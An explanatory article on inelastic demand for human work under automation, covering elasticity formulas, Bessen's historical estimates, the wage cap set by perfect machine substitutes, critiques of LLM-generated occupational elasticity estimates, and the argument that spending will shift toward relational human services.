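# Inelastic demand for human work, and whether it can last when machines do the work more cheaply

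## What it means for demand for human work to be inelastic

Demand for human work is the amount of labour that employers and households want to buy at each level of pay. They usually buy less as pay rises, and economists call demand inelastic when the drop is small. A hospital still has to staff its wards after nurses win a pay rise, and most parents keep paying for child care when it gets more expensive because they have jobs to go to. Inelastic demand gives nurses, teachers, child-care workers and many experts some bargaining power, since higher pay eliminates few of their jobs.

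Machines that can weigh evidence, handle objects and respond to feelings could change that. Economists disagree about what would happen if such machines did the work for less. Some expect buyers to keep paying for human work because a human did it. Others think the price of the machine would limit what a person could earn, and still others expect households to shift their spending to new machine-made goods. Much of the argument is about how buyers respond to prices, and the word "inelastic" has two meanings in it, one bad for workers and one good.

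### Elasticities, derived demand and the labour share

The own-price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. The figure is negative because people buy less when the price rises, but economists usually drop the minus sign. If a 10% price rise cuts purchases by 3%, the elasticity is 0.3. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is below 1 and elastic when it is above 1. As textbook chapters such as *Labor Demand Elasticities* explain, when demand for a group of workers is inelastic, a pay rise increases the group's total earnings even after the job losses, and when demand is elastic, total earnings fall.

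Elasticity can differ from one stretch of a demand curve to another. In the chapter's example, an employer hires ten more workers for every $2 off the wage. When the wage is $12 and there are ten workers, a $2 cut lowers the wage by 17% and doubles employment to twenty. When the wage is $4 and there are fifty workers, the same $2 cut lowers the wage by 50% but raises employment by only 20%, to sixty. Demand is therefore elastic at the higher wage and inelastic at the lower one, even though the employer follows the same hiring rule at both.

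The income elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the buyer's income rises by one percent. Economists call a good with an income elasticity above 1 a luxury. *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), gives health care as an example and contrasts it with cars and fridges, which richer households don't necessarily buy more of. Demand for a service can be inelastic in price even if the service is a luxury in this sense. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily producers or buyers swap human work for machine work when the relative price of the two changes. *Labor Demand*, Angrist's (2024) MIT lecture notes, defines it as the percentage change in the ratio of machines to workers for each one percent change in the ratio of their prices, with output unchanged. σ is zero if every bus needs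 one driver, and infinite if machines and workers are interchangeable.

Most demand for workers is derived demand, which exists because people want what the workers produce. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall gave the example of bread, which people want for itself, and the flour mill and oven, which they want only for the bread. He treated labour the same way, so that the demand for plasterers derives from the demand for houses. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, goes further, arguing that nobody wants labour as such and that a restaurant hires waiters to get orders taken, customers reassured and mistakes corrected. Whether this is true of every service is disputed, since some diners may want to be served by a person. Derived demand means that any occupation has at least two own-price elasticities, one for the product and one for the worker, and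 they may be far apart.

There is also more than one way to measure what happens to workers. Employment is the number of people at work, the wage is what an hour of work earns, and the labour share is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of machines, land and other assets. The American labour share was at its lowest recorded level in the second quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In the third quarter it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau's series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), which divides the pay of everyone working in the sector by the value of the sector's output.

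People often confuse these measures. Albrecht rightly objects that a falling labour share is not the same as falling demand for labour. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share drops from 60% to 45%, total pay still rises from 60 to 90. Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that when AI takes over the simpler tasks in a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer applicants qualify and pay rises. If AI instead lets less expert people do the whole job, more of them apply and pay falls, even as employment grows.

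### Inelastic demand for the product

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas describes a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. The firm sells all ten. Then each worker becomes able to make ten a day. The cost and price of a calculator fall, but customers still want about ten a day. One worker can now make them all, so the firm dismisses the other nine. If customers had bought far more calculators at the lower price, the firm would have hired more workers.

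A general rule lies behind this, and Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives it in a few lines. Employment equals the number of units sold divided by output per worker. In a competitive market the price of a unit is the wage divided by output per worker, so if productivity doubles and the wage stays put, the price halves. With a constant product elasticity, written η, buyers then take 2^η times as many units. Each unit needs half the labour. Employment therefore changes by a factor of 2^η ÷ 2, and for any rise in productivity by a factor A the result is

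employment changes by a factor of A^(η − 1).

If productivity doubles, employment falls by 13% when the product elasticity is 0.8 and rises by 41% when it is 1.5. In the calculator firm's case, demand does not respond to price (η = 0) and productivity rises tenfold (A = 10), so the firm keeps a tenth of its workforce. With an elasticity of 1.5, it would have grown from ten workers to about 32.

In *Automation and jobs*, Bessen used the rule to explain why American cotton, steel and car makers added jobs for decades while they automated, and then shed them. In the nineteenth century output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. His estimates of the product elasticity, which he calls very rough, fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007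 for cars. Elasticity fell because demand became saturated. Early in the nineteenth century, he writes, the average adult had one set of clothes, so people wanted much more cloth when it became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most closets were full. Broadwoven textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though trade accounts for part of that loss.

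When a worker's productivity rises, inelastic demand for the product is bad for employment, but it need not lower the pay of those who stay. Imas draws on a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job consists of several tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker has more time for each of the others, which raises the value of the whole. The one calculator maker who stays may well earn more than before, while the other nine lose their jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, states the same condition: higher productivity can raise jobs or wages if demand for the output grows at least as fast, and otherwise firms may cut either.

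### Inelastic demand for the worker

When workers' pay rises but their productivity stays the same, inelastic demand for their work protects them. Marshall identified four conditions for this when he asked when a shortage of plasterers would sharply raise their pay. First, plasterers must be essential to the house, with no good substitute available at a moderate price. Second, demand for houses must be "stiff and inelastic". Third, plasterers' wages must be a small part of the cost of building. If they make up 2% of it, a 50% rise adds 1% to the price of a house, and very few buyers are put off. Fourth, other suppliers, such as bricklayers, must be unable to find work elsewhere when building slows, so that they accept less and leave more money for the plasterers.

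John Hicks later put the argument into mathematical form, and textbooks now teach it as the Hicks–Marshall laws of derived demand. Demand for a category of workers is more elastic when:

1. demand for the product is more elastic;
2. employers can more easily replace the workers with something else;
3. the supply of the replacement is more elastic, so that its price does not jump when employers turn to it;
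4. the workers' pay is a larger share of total cost.

American airline pilots illustrate the laws. Their salaries are small compared with the cost of fuel and aircraft, and an airline cannot put unskilled staff in the cockpit. Before deregulation in 1978, many airlines also had no competitor on many of their routes, and pilots' pay was high. Deregulation brought competition, which made each airline's customers more sensitive to its fares. Many airlines then won pay cuts from their pilots, even though flying a plane had not become any easier. Truck drivers are a second case, also from *Labor Demand Elasticities*. Anyone with a truck, a licence and a telephone can carry full loads, but few new firms enter the business of combining many small shipments, because it requires a network of terminals. In 1991 union drivers earned 28.4 cents a mile in the full-load business and 35.8 cents in the small-shipment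 business.

For two inputs, workers and machines, the first, second and fourth laws fit into one formula. Let s be the machines' share of total cost. Assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that firms compete, and that they can get as many machines as they like at the going price. Then, as Angrist sets out, the own-wage elasticity of demand for the worker is

sσ + (1 − s)η.

The elasticity is a weighted average of how easily the firm can do without the worker (σ) and how easily customers can do without the product (η). With s = 0.4, η = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, it is 0.68, so a 10% pay rise eliminates about 7% of the jobs. If machines become a better replacement for the worker, raising σ to 3 while η stays the same, the elasticity rises to 1.68 and the same pay rise eliminates about 17% of the jobs.

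The formula also shows an exception to the fourth law. A small share in costs protects a worker only if η is larger than σ, meaning customers can give up the product more easily than the firm can replace the worker. An expert whose fee is a tiny part of the total bill has an own-wage elasticity close to σ, so the fee is safe while no machine can do the job and σ is low. Once a machine can do it, σ rises and the small share no longer protects the fee.

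### When the machine gets cheaper

Workers facing automation have a different problem from Marshall's plasterers. Their own pay has not moved; the price of the machine has fallen. Under the same assumptions Angrist gives the result for this case too. When the machine's price changes by 1%, demand for labour changes by

s(σ − η)%.

When a machine gets cheaper, firms use fewer workers for each unit they make. This is the substitution effect, and it depends on σ. The product also becomes cheaper, so firms sell more of it and need more of every input. This is the scale effect, and it depends on η. Suppose the machine's price falls by 10%, pay does not change, and s = 0.4 and η = 0.8 as before.

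| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the product | −4% | −4% |
| Units sold | +3.2% | +3.2% |
| Workers per unit | −2% | −12% |
| Employment | +1.2% | −8.8% |
| Labour's share of the industry's revenue (60% before) | 61.2% | 55.2% |

These are approximations for small changes. *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2011) corrects Hicks's formula because cost shares change as firms substitute one input for another.

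The product elasticity η has opposite effects on workers in the two formulas. In the first, a low η protects workers who ask for more pay. In the second, it limits the extra sales that would have made up for the jobs lost to cheaper machines. For example, if patients will have an operation at almost any price, a nurse is in a stronger position to ask for higher pay. But if robots get cheaper, those patients won't have more operations just because the price falls, so there is little new work to replace what the robots take over.

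When machines get cheaper, employment falls if σ is greater than η, while labour's share of the industry's revenue falls if σ is greater than 1, whatever the value of η. With σ = 1.2 and η = 1.5, the cheaper machine raises employment by 1.2% but lowers labour's share from 60% to about 59.5%. If workers cannot leave for other jobs and nobody new can join, employment stays the same and wages change instead. They would rise by about 1.8% in one of the table's two cases and fall by about 5.2% in the other.

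A product elasticity above 1 therefore does not guarantee that employment will grow when machines replace workers instead of making them more productive. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers as well as people. At a product elasticity of 1.5, where employment should grow under Bessen's rule, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points and 21.6 fewer people had jobs, 13.0 because of hiring that never took place and 8.6 because of layoffs. At elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, because firms grew enough to take on AI workers without giving up human ones. AI did about a third of the work in every case. The exact figures depend on how the simulation is built, but the direction is what the formula predicts.

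### A machine that does the job just as well

The limiting case is a machine that buyers regard as a perfect substitute for human work, so that σ is infinite. Martin Osborne's *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* works through this case for a firm with two interchangeable inputs. At any level of output, the firm buys only the cheaper input, and it is indifferent between them if their prices are equal. Suppose a machine does an hour's worth of work for a price m. If the wage is below m, the firm uses people for all the work, and if the wage is exactly m, it may use them for any share of it. If the wage is above m, the firm hires nobody, so no one is paid more than m.

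Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, adjusts the ceiling for differences in productivity. If a person does in one hour what takes the machine two, the ceiling is the price of two machine hours. He also notes that the ceiling doesn't depend on how many people can do the work. Long training and a shortage of recruits can hold up a profession's pay for generations, but they cannot lift it above the price of a perfect substitute. Wages stay under m rather than falling to zero, and m could be high if the machines are expensive to run. Where people already work for less than m, the ceiling has no effect. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, bases his theory of pay in an automated economy on the same result, with the cost of computing capacity in place of m.

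Because of the cap, past elasticities can be a poor guide to demand for human work once machines can do it. Suppose that tutors charge $40 an hour and that researchers, studying a market with only human tutors, estimate the elasticity of demand for them at 0.3. If tutors raised their prices by 10%, they could expect to lose about 3% of their work. Then a machine tutor arrives at $5 an hour, and parents consider it just as good. Demand for human tutors is now zero at any price above $5. The 0.3 was a sound estimate of how families behaved when the alternative to a human tutor was no tutor, but it doesn't measure how many human tutors they will hire when the alternative is a good tutor at $5. At most it gives a rough idea of how many hours of tutoring of any kind they will want, and even that is uncertain because the estimate comes from prices eight times as high.

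Bessen limits his model to products that have no close substitutes, or whose substitutes barely change in price. He adds that once machines replace people completely, demand for the product no longer affects employment, because no workers are needed to make it. He found only one such case among the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he attributed largely to automation. But he limited his argument to the ten or twenty years after he wrote, partly because AI might later replace many more occupations completely.

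The cap on human pay depends on machines being perfect substitutes for people. Albrecht accepts the logic but disputes this premise, on which he thinks the whole argument depends. He objects that machines make errors, customers may not trust them, and a hospital cannot rearrange its legal liability overnight. Zhu also thinks that perfect substitution overstates the case. In his more general version, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is finite, and the ratio of human pay to machine cost rises as human work becomes scarcer relative to machine work. If the amount of machine work grows tenfold relative to human work, that ratio roughly doubles at σ = 3 and rises by only about a quarter at σ = 10. Because the machine's cost is falling at the same time, human pay may rise or fall. The falling cost still pulls pay down, more strongly the closer the substitute, but it no longer sets a strict cap.

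### Why demand grows more elastic with time

Demand for workers responds more strongly to wages over years than over months, because perfect substitutes rarely appear quickly but imperfect ones accumulate. Customers need time to find alternatives to a product whose price has gone up, and some of those alternatives do not exist yet. Employers need time to reorganise. New York State requires a lifeguard at every public swimming pool, so a city whose lifeguards win a pay rise has to pay it this summer, but when it next builds, it can put up fewer and larger pools. If equipment makers' factories are already busy, a rush of orders from employers trying to save on labour only raises the price of machines until the makers add capacity.

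Estimates in *Labor Demand Elasticities* fit this pattern. Among British manufacturing firms between 1974 and 1982, the short-run elasticity of demand for workers, before firms had changed their methods, was 0.53. The substitution effect averaged 0.45 over 32 studies. In the long run, when both the substitution and scale effects have had time to operate, the elasticity was 0.93 in a study of British plants and between 1.0 and 1.4 in a study of British coal mines. Demand that looks clearly inelastic over a year or two may therefore have an elasticity close to 1, the line between inelastic and elastic, over ten years.

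In the 1980s, many Palestinians worked by the day on Israeli farms and building sites. The first Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, interrupted the supply of these workers, and Angrist used the interruptions in his own research to study how Israeli employers responded to the price of Palestinian labour. Demand was surprisingly inelastic, which gave the workers potential power over their pay, though he notes that it did not last.

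## Kinds of work for which demand is inelastic today

OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), published in April, estimates how strongly demand responds to price in 921 occupations, which account for 99.7% of US employment. Much as most people would expect, it estimates that when care and teaching get cheaper, buyers purchase only a little more of them. But the figures are a language model's guesses. Studies of actual hiring are more reliable, though each is much narrower, and they often measure demand for the worker, whereas OpenAI's figures estimate demand for the service.

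### OpenAI's estimates for 921 occupations

Richmond built a profile of each occupation from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do in each job, and gave it to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. The model's task was to identify what the occupation produces, such as legal advice or restaurant service, and then estimate how much more of it people, firms and governments would buy over the next two or three years if cheaper production lowered the customer's price by 10% and quality stayed the same. Richmond instructed the model to ignore both AI and the demand for workers, so all of these figures describe demand for the service.

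The estimated price elasticity of demand is 0.8 for home health aides and housekeeping cleaners, 0.7 for child-care workers, and between 0.3 and 0.45 for teachers. Demand for graphic designers and software developers is among the most elastic. Under Bessen's rule for employment, small differences in elasticity have a large effect on the number of jobs. If productivity doubled and the price halved, the number of child-care workers would fall by 19% and the number of teachers by 32% to 38%.

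Richmond combines elasticity with two other measures. One is exposure, the share of a job's working time spent on tasks a language model could affect. The other is whether the job needs a human. The need can be physical, as it is for plumbers. It can be regulatory, when the law requires a licensed person to make a decision or take responsibility for the result. Court reporters rank in the top five on some measures of exposure, yet most American jurisdictions still require a human to certify each transcript. The need can also be relational, when the value of the service depends on trust, care or teaching. Richmond admits that this last category rests largely on what people prefer today. A general preference for human contact does not count, so customer service representatives fall outside all three categories, although many callers would rather talk to a person.

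Among the exposed jobs, Richmond expects growth in those where lower prices would bring in enough extra business to outweigh the labour saved. These make up 12% of employment. In another 24%, demand would not grow enough but the job needs a human, so the work will be reorganised and may employ fewer people. In a further 18%, demand would not grow enough and the need for a human is weak, so the jobs are at higher risk of automation. The other 46% of jobs should see less change in the short term. On this view, the law can still require lawyers while the profession shrinks, because each lawyer handles far more work and lower fees attract few new clients. Richmond stresses that the groups are not forecasts of job losses.

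### How far to trust the guesses

Richmond calls elasticity the least directly observed part of the framework. The prompt instructed the model to keep its estimate close to zero wherever emergencies, legal mandates, public budgets, insurance payments or licensing limit the quantity. The model then estimated that demand for health, care and public services is inelastic. It may well be right, but its estimates partly reflect that instruction, so they cannot confirm that these constraints make demand inelastic.

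Some entries are odd, too. Richmond lists home health aides with firefighters among the least elastic occupations, although the aides' elasticity of 0.8 is about twice that of teachers. Richmond also gives an elasticity for chief executives, though it is hard to say which customers see a price for their output. The main text gives GPT-5.4 as the source of the estimates, but the appendix gives GPT-5.4-mini.

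The method resembles that of *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), which used GPT to measure attributes of material such as Congressional remarks and school curricula. A speech contains what the model has to rate, but a job description does not show how many more hours of child care parents would buy at a lower price, so the model has to infer that from what it learned about the economy in training.

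Elasticity estimates depend on which language model makes them. *The Labor Market Impacts of AI in Türkiye*, a blog summary of a forthcoming working paper, applies Richmond's framework to 27.7 million private-sector workers in Turkey, using elasticities from three language models in turn and holding everything else fixed. The share of workers in jobs that should grow is 3.5% with estimates from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and 19.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's elasticities are consistently about 0.25 higher than the others. That is a modest disagreement for guesses of this kind, but most of the occupational groups that changed category had been between 0.8 and 1, and the shift pushed seven of them above 1. Richmond's home health aides and cleaners are just as close to 1, but the teachers are not.

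Assumptions about the industry matter even more. Turkey's three million sales workers were first classified among the jobs that should grow. But about 71% of them work in retail, where shoppers buy little more when costs fall, and adjusting for this moved the whole group out of that category. Depending on such choices, the share of Turkish employment in jobs that should grow ranges from 0.6% to 31.5%.

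Exposure scores, the framework's other main component, can be just as unstable. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models score identical tasks by the same rules, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Their county-level estimates switched from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one, depending on which model did the scoring. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports their advice to publish results from several models and quotes their more basic objection that the approach is circular, because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring.

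Richmond checks the framework against records of what people use ChatGPT for at work. Usage is about three times as high in the jobs at higher automation risk as in the jobs facing less immediate pressure, which lends some support to the exposure scores. The records provide little evidence about the elasticities, because usage is almost identical in the jobs that should grow (22.7% of working time) and the jobs at risk (23.8%), and only the demand estimates and the need for a human separate the two groups. Unemployment since early 2024 has risen most in the group where Richmond expected the least change.

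Better evidence would have to come from prices and purchases. Imas thinks the elasticity of consumer demand and the number of different tasks in a job decide whether an exposed occupation hires or dismisses workers. He has called for a "Manhattan Project" to gather more real-time economic data, according to the magazine The Argument. Money alone would not solve the problem for a lot of care and expert work, because a nurse's hour is part of a hospital bill and has no price of its own. Where a price does change, economists still have to establish that a change in costs caused it, since a surge in demand would raise price and quantity together and make buyers look indifferent to price.

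### What school districts do when teachers cost more

Richmond cites a firmer number for teachers, an elasticity of 0.72 from *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining* (Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg, 2025), as one of the published results with which GPT's estimates are "largely consistent". Richmond places the teachers in Wisconsin, but the data come from Pennsylvania. More seriously, 0.72 is the elasticity of demand for teachers, while GPT's 0.3 to 0.45 is supposed to be the elasticity of demand for teaching.

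Pennsylvania's teacher unions negotiate pay district by district, and the contracts do not fix how many teachers a district must employ. Angerhofer and colleagues model each district as dividing a fixed budget between teachers and everything else, such as buildings, computers and other staff. They followed about 420 districts over roughly ten years to see how this division changed as teachers became more expensive. The districts spent a larger share of their budgets on teachers, cutting other spending to keep some of the posts. The elasticity was therefore below 1. It would have been exactly 1 if the share had stayed constant. The estimates range from 0.68 to 0.80, depending on the statistical controls. At 0.72, a 10% rise in the cost of a teacher eliminates about 7% of the posts.

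The formula for the own-wage elasticity, sσ + (1 − s)η, roughly reproduces the published 0.72. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between teachers and everything else, η is the product elasticity, and s is the share of spending that goes to everything else. The regression behind the 0.72 implies a σ of about 0.54. Assuming a fixed budget means setting η to 1, because total spending on schooling never changes. Teachers' pay and benefits take up roughly 43% of the average district's spending, so s is 57%. The formula then gives 0.57 × 0.54 + 0.43 × 1, or 0.74.

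The 0.72 therefore doesn't measure how much more teaching people would want if it became cheaper, because that response is an assumption of the model. It does measure how hard it was for Pennsylvania's districts to replace teachers with the buildings, software and support staff of the 2010s. Like the estimate for tutors before the $5 machine arrived, it would not apply to a machine that could teach a class.

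The evidence on manual services is thinner. Richmond cites a 2013 paper by the economists David Autor and David Dorn for the point that demand for manual work is often relatively price-inelastic. As Richmond words it, the point concerns demand for the work rather than for the service. It agrees in direction with GPT's estimates for aides, cleaners and child-care workers, but Richmond takes no figure from the paper that could show whether the elasticity for a home health aide is 0.8 or 0.4. Under Bessen's rule, doubling productivity would eliminate 13% of the jobs at 0.8 and 34% at 0.4.

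| Work | Elasticity | Demand for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health aides | 0.8 | the service | GPT's estimate |
| Housekeeping cleaners | 0.8 | the service | GPT's estimate |
| Child-care workers | 0.7 | the service | GPT's estimate |
| Teachers, US | 0.3 to 0.45 | the service | GPT's estimate |
| Teachers, Pennsylvania | 0.72 | the worker | Spending by school districts |

### Why buyers hardly respond, and what a cheap machine would change

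Demand for some services is inelastic because they are necessities. A cheaper fire brigade does not lead to more fires, and a parent with a job needs child care on every working day, whatever it costs. Machines would not change that need, but parents have needed a person to meet it only because nothing else could. Inelastic demand for a necessary service therefore protects workers only as long as people have to provide it.

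Legal staffing rules are more durable, because they still apply when machines get cheaper. How much work they protect depends on what they require. New York requires a lifeguard at each public pool, which protects whole shifts. The rule on court transcripts requires a human to certify the record. If software could produce the transcript, one reporter might certify what several now take down by hand, and courts could comply while employing far fewer reporters. Cheap machines also give employers and taxpayers a new reason to press for looser rules.

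In health care and schooling, a third party often pays, which weakens the user's response to price. Suppose a patient pays a tenth of the price of a $200 consultation and an insurer pays the rest. If the price halves, the patient saves $10 and probably makes few extra appointments, so demand looks inelastic. But the insurer saves $90 per consultation. If a machine could give the same result at half the price, the insurer would have a strong reason to steer patients towards it, even if they cared little about the saving.

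Richmond's instructions to the model look mistaken about public budgets, because they treat a fixed budget as a reason to put the elasticity near zero. If a health service has a fixed sum for home visits and a waiting list, and the cost of a visit halves, it can pay for twice as many visits, which is an elasticity of 1. The elasticity is near zero only when the number of visits is fixed, as it would be if every patient who needed one already had it. Many public services probably lie between the two, so GPT's low elasticities for them may be underestimates.

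Demand for an expert's work can also be inelastic because the fee is a small share of the buyer's costs. The Hicks–Marshall laws imply that a small fee protects the expert only while nothing else can do the job, but it also means that the buyer gains little by switching to a machine. Suppose an engineer charges $20,000 to check the design of a $2 million building. A free machine would save the developer 1% of the building's cost, so it would not be worth using if it raised the chance of losing the whole building by more than one percentage point. Experts in this position could keep their work for some time after machines become nearly as good, but the small fee stops protecting them once the machines are at least as reliable.

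The most obvious reason demand for some work is inelastic is the lack of a substitute, which a capable machine would provide. Richmond accepts that progress in robotics could change which jobs physically need a person, and that changes in taste could change which jobs depend on human relationships.

### How demand for a product becomes inelastic

Demand for a service can also become less elastic simply because the service gets cheap. Bessen estimates that the elasticities of demand for cotton, steel and cars in America each fell from above 2 to below 0.2 as the goods became cheaper. His explanation starts from an idea of the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who in 1844 considered what would happen if stone became cheaper. People who already used stone would save money, and others would begin to use it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Buyers pay for every use that is worth more to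 them than the price.

People value their first set of clothes much more than curtains. A cut in the price of cloth therefore makes many new uses affordable while cloth is expensive, but only a few once it is cheap. Bessen proves that when the values of different uses follow one of several common distributions, including the normal and the lognormal, the elasticity of demand is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones. A lognormal version of the model closely fits purchases of cotton, steel and cars, over 97 years for cars and longer for the other two.

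He finds that prices mattered more than incomes in this history. Between 1810 and 2011 American income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight-hundredfold and the price of cloth fell to about a thousandth of its former level. Each boom also began with a particular invention: the power loom in 1814 for cotton, the Bessemer process in 1856 for steel, and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913 for cars. Employment in car making appears to have peaked almost a century after employment in textiles. Primary steel employed over 500,000 production workers in 1958 and 100,000 in 2011.

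A service with an elasticity of 0.8 today, GPT's figure for home health aides, might keep that elasticity at any price, or its elasticity might fall in proportion to the price, as it does in Bessen's model when the values follow an exponential distribution. The table compares the two cases for a small price cut and a very large one.

| | Elasticity stays at 0.8 | Elasticity falls with the price |
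|---|---|---|
| Units sold after a 10% price cut | +8.8% | +8.3% |
| Units sold after a 90% price cut | 6.3 times as many | 2.1 times as many |
| Employment, if labour per unit also falls by 90% | −37% | −79% |

No survey or natural experiment could distinguish the two cases from a 10% price change, the change Richmond asked GPT about. The cases differ noticeably only after price falls as large as capable machines might bring, and by then the difference in employment is more than 40% of the original jobs. The calculation assumes that people remain in charge of the work and get more done, as Bessen's weavers did. If machines replaced them outright, employment would be zero in both columns.

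It is unclear whether demand for care and teaching is already at the saturated end of the curve. Bessen compared American industries between 1984 and 2007 and found that computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing but a weak increase in employment elsewhere. For example, the number of paralegals grew as software for searching legal documents spread. He had predicted this pattern because he expected demand for manufactured goods to be more saturated, on average, than demand in other industries. In discussing AI, he supposes for the sake of argument that demand for many health and financial services is currently highly elastic, which seems to conflict with GPT's low figures for health and care. Part of the conflict may arise because the non-manufacturing industries range from software to restaurants and could easily include both elastic and inelastic services.

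If Bessen's supposition is right, cheaper health care would at first create jobs, because many people go without treatment they would buy at a lower price. He warns that the growth would not last if AI cut costs quickly, because demand would become less elastic as people's needs were met. Health care could then lose jobs, as textiles did.

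## The view that people will keep paying for human work because it is human

Demand for cloth stopped growing once people had all the clothes they wanted. That left households with money for other things, and some economists expect people to spend much of such money on other people's time. Imas gives the fullest statement of this view in *What will be scarce?*. He is an economist at the University of Chicago and Director of AGI Economics at the AI company Google DeepMind. He calls goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them the "relational sector", and he expects their share of spending to grow as machines take over producing the rest.

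Imas starts from the commodity, a product whose value doesn't depend on who made it. Before industrialisation, people usually knew the weaver of their shirt and the baker of their bread. Factories broke the work into standard steps, and buyers stopped caring who performed them. Imas supposes, while calling it a big if, that machines will be able to produce every commodity, including legal briefs, images and readings of X-rays. His case therefore depends on buyers still wanting a person to do the work when the machine's version is much cheaper, not on machines staying clumsy or unreliable.

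The relational sector is much wider than art and live performance. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, child-care workers, fitness trainers, clergy and hotel staff, whose attention, memory or warmth is part of what the customer pays for. By his count, these fields employ nearly 50 million Americans. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, quotes him calling artists and performers red herrings. He says baristas are a better example because customers like dealing with people.

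### Where the saved money goes

Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on goods, and automation cuts the price of those goods to $10,000. The household has $30,000 left for other things, so its real income has risen even though its pay has not. A family with two cars gets little from a third, so the household will probably spend most of the money on goods with an income elasticity above 1. If many of those goods are relational, demand for human work grows there while it shrinks in the automated sectors.

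Economists call such shifts structural change, and their standard example is farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today, though Americans eat more now. Machines let fewer farmers grow far more food, and its price fell. Because people can only eat so much, they spent a smaller share of their income on food and more on manufactured goods and, later, services. Workers moved into those industries, and farming became a small part of the economy.

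People may not spend the money on human work. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said it was not obvious that they would spend it on services instead of on more automated goods.

Part of the explanation is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. In a simplified economy of 100 workers, 50 each make one shirt a day and 50 each teach one lesson a day. They all earn the same, so a lesson costs as much as a shirt. Then machines let each shirt maker produce ten shirts a day, while a lesson still takes as long as before. Schools have to match factory pay to keep their teachers, so a lesson now costs as much as ten shirts. If people still want one lesson for every shirt, the economy ends up with about 91 teachers and 9 shirt makers, who produce 91 lessons and 91 shirts a day. That is 82% more of both than before, and 91% of all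 spending goes on lessons.

Imas sees the rising cost of schools and hospitals, which governments and parents usually consider a problem, as a reason that people would still have jobs, since money and workers move to whatever machines cannot make cheaper. In Baumol's time, machines could not make lessons cheaper because nobody knew how to automate them. Automating a service in the relational sector would remove part of what customers are paying for, because they want a person to provide it.

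### How much of the shift comes from rising incomes

Baumol's effect works through prices, but Imas thinks that rising incomes matter more. He relies on Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, who tried to separate the two. They sorted consumption into agriculture, manufacturing and services. They then fitted one model of demand to 60,925 observations of American households, to household surveys from India, and to records from 39 countries since the Second World War. Many earlier models assumed that differences in income elasticity fade quickly as people get richer, whereas this one lets them persist at any income. In simplified form, its equation for services is

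log(service workers ÷ manufacturing workers) = (1 − σ) × log(service price ÷ manufacturing price) + (1 − σ)(ε − 1) × log(real consumption) + a constant.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the three kinds of product, and ε measures how strongly demand for services responds to income, with manufacturing set at 1. The first term is Baumol's effect. If σ is below 1, people cut back only a little on services that become more expensive, so spending and workers move towards them. The second term is the income effect. If ε is above 1, workers move into services as people get richer. Every estimate of σ was below 1, and every estimate of ε was above 1. For the average American household, the estimated income elasticity was 0.37 for agricultural products, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services.

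Comin and colleagues then measured how much of the predicted movement of workers within countries prices and incomes could each account for. Between agriculture and manufacturing, prices alone account for 2% and incomes alone for 98%. Between services and manufacturing, prices alone account for 27% and incomes alone for 84%, which total more than 100% because prices and incomes moved together. If the overlap is attributed entirely to prices, incomes account for 73%. Imas and Albrecht both quote a figure of over 75%, which comes from the 2019 revision of Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015), an earlier draft with the same title.

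Both figures are shares of what the model predicts. The model accounts for 97% of the variation in the ratio of farm workers to manufacturing workers, but only 57% for services. The economist Timo Boppart, using American data and a different model, attributed the move into services roughly equally to prices and incomes. It seems safe to conclude that rising incomes drove a large part of that move, but the exact share is uncertain.

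Rich and poor households differ in the same way. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. Going by the three elasticities, they should have spent roughly 1.7 times as much on agricultural products, 3.4 times as much on manufactured goods and 5.8 times as much on services. Imas reports that the gap was much wider than 4.3 times for eating out, entertainment and education, which he considers strongly relational. But we can't tell from spending figures what people valued in these purchases. University fees pay for laboratories and a degree as well as teaching, and a restaurant bill covers food and rent as well as service.

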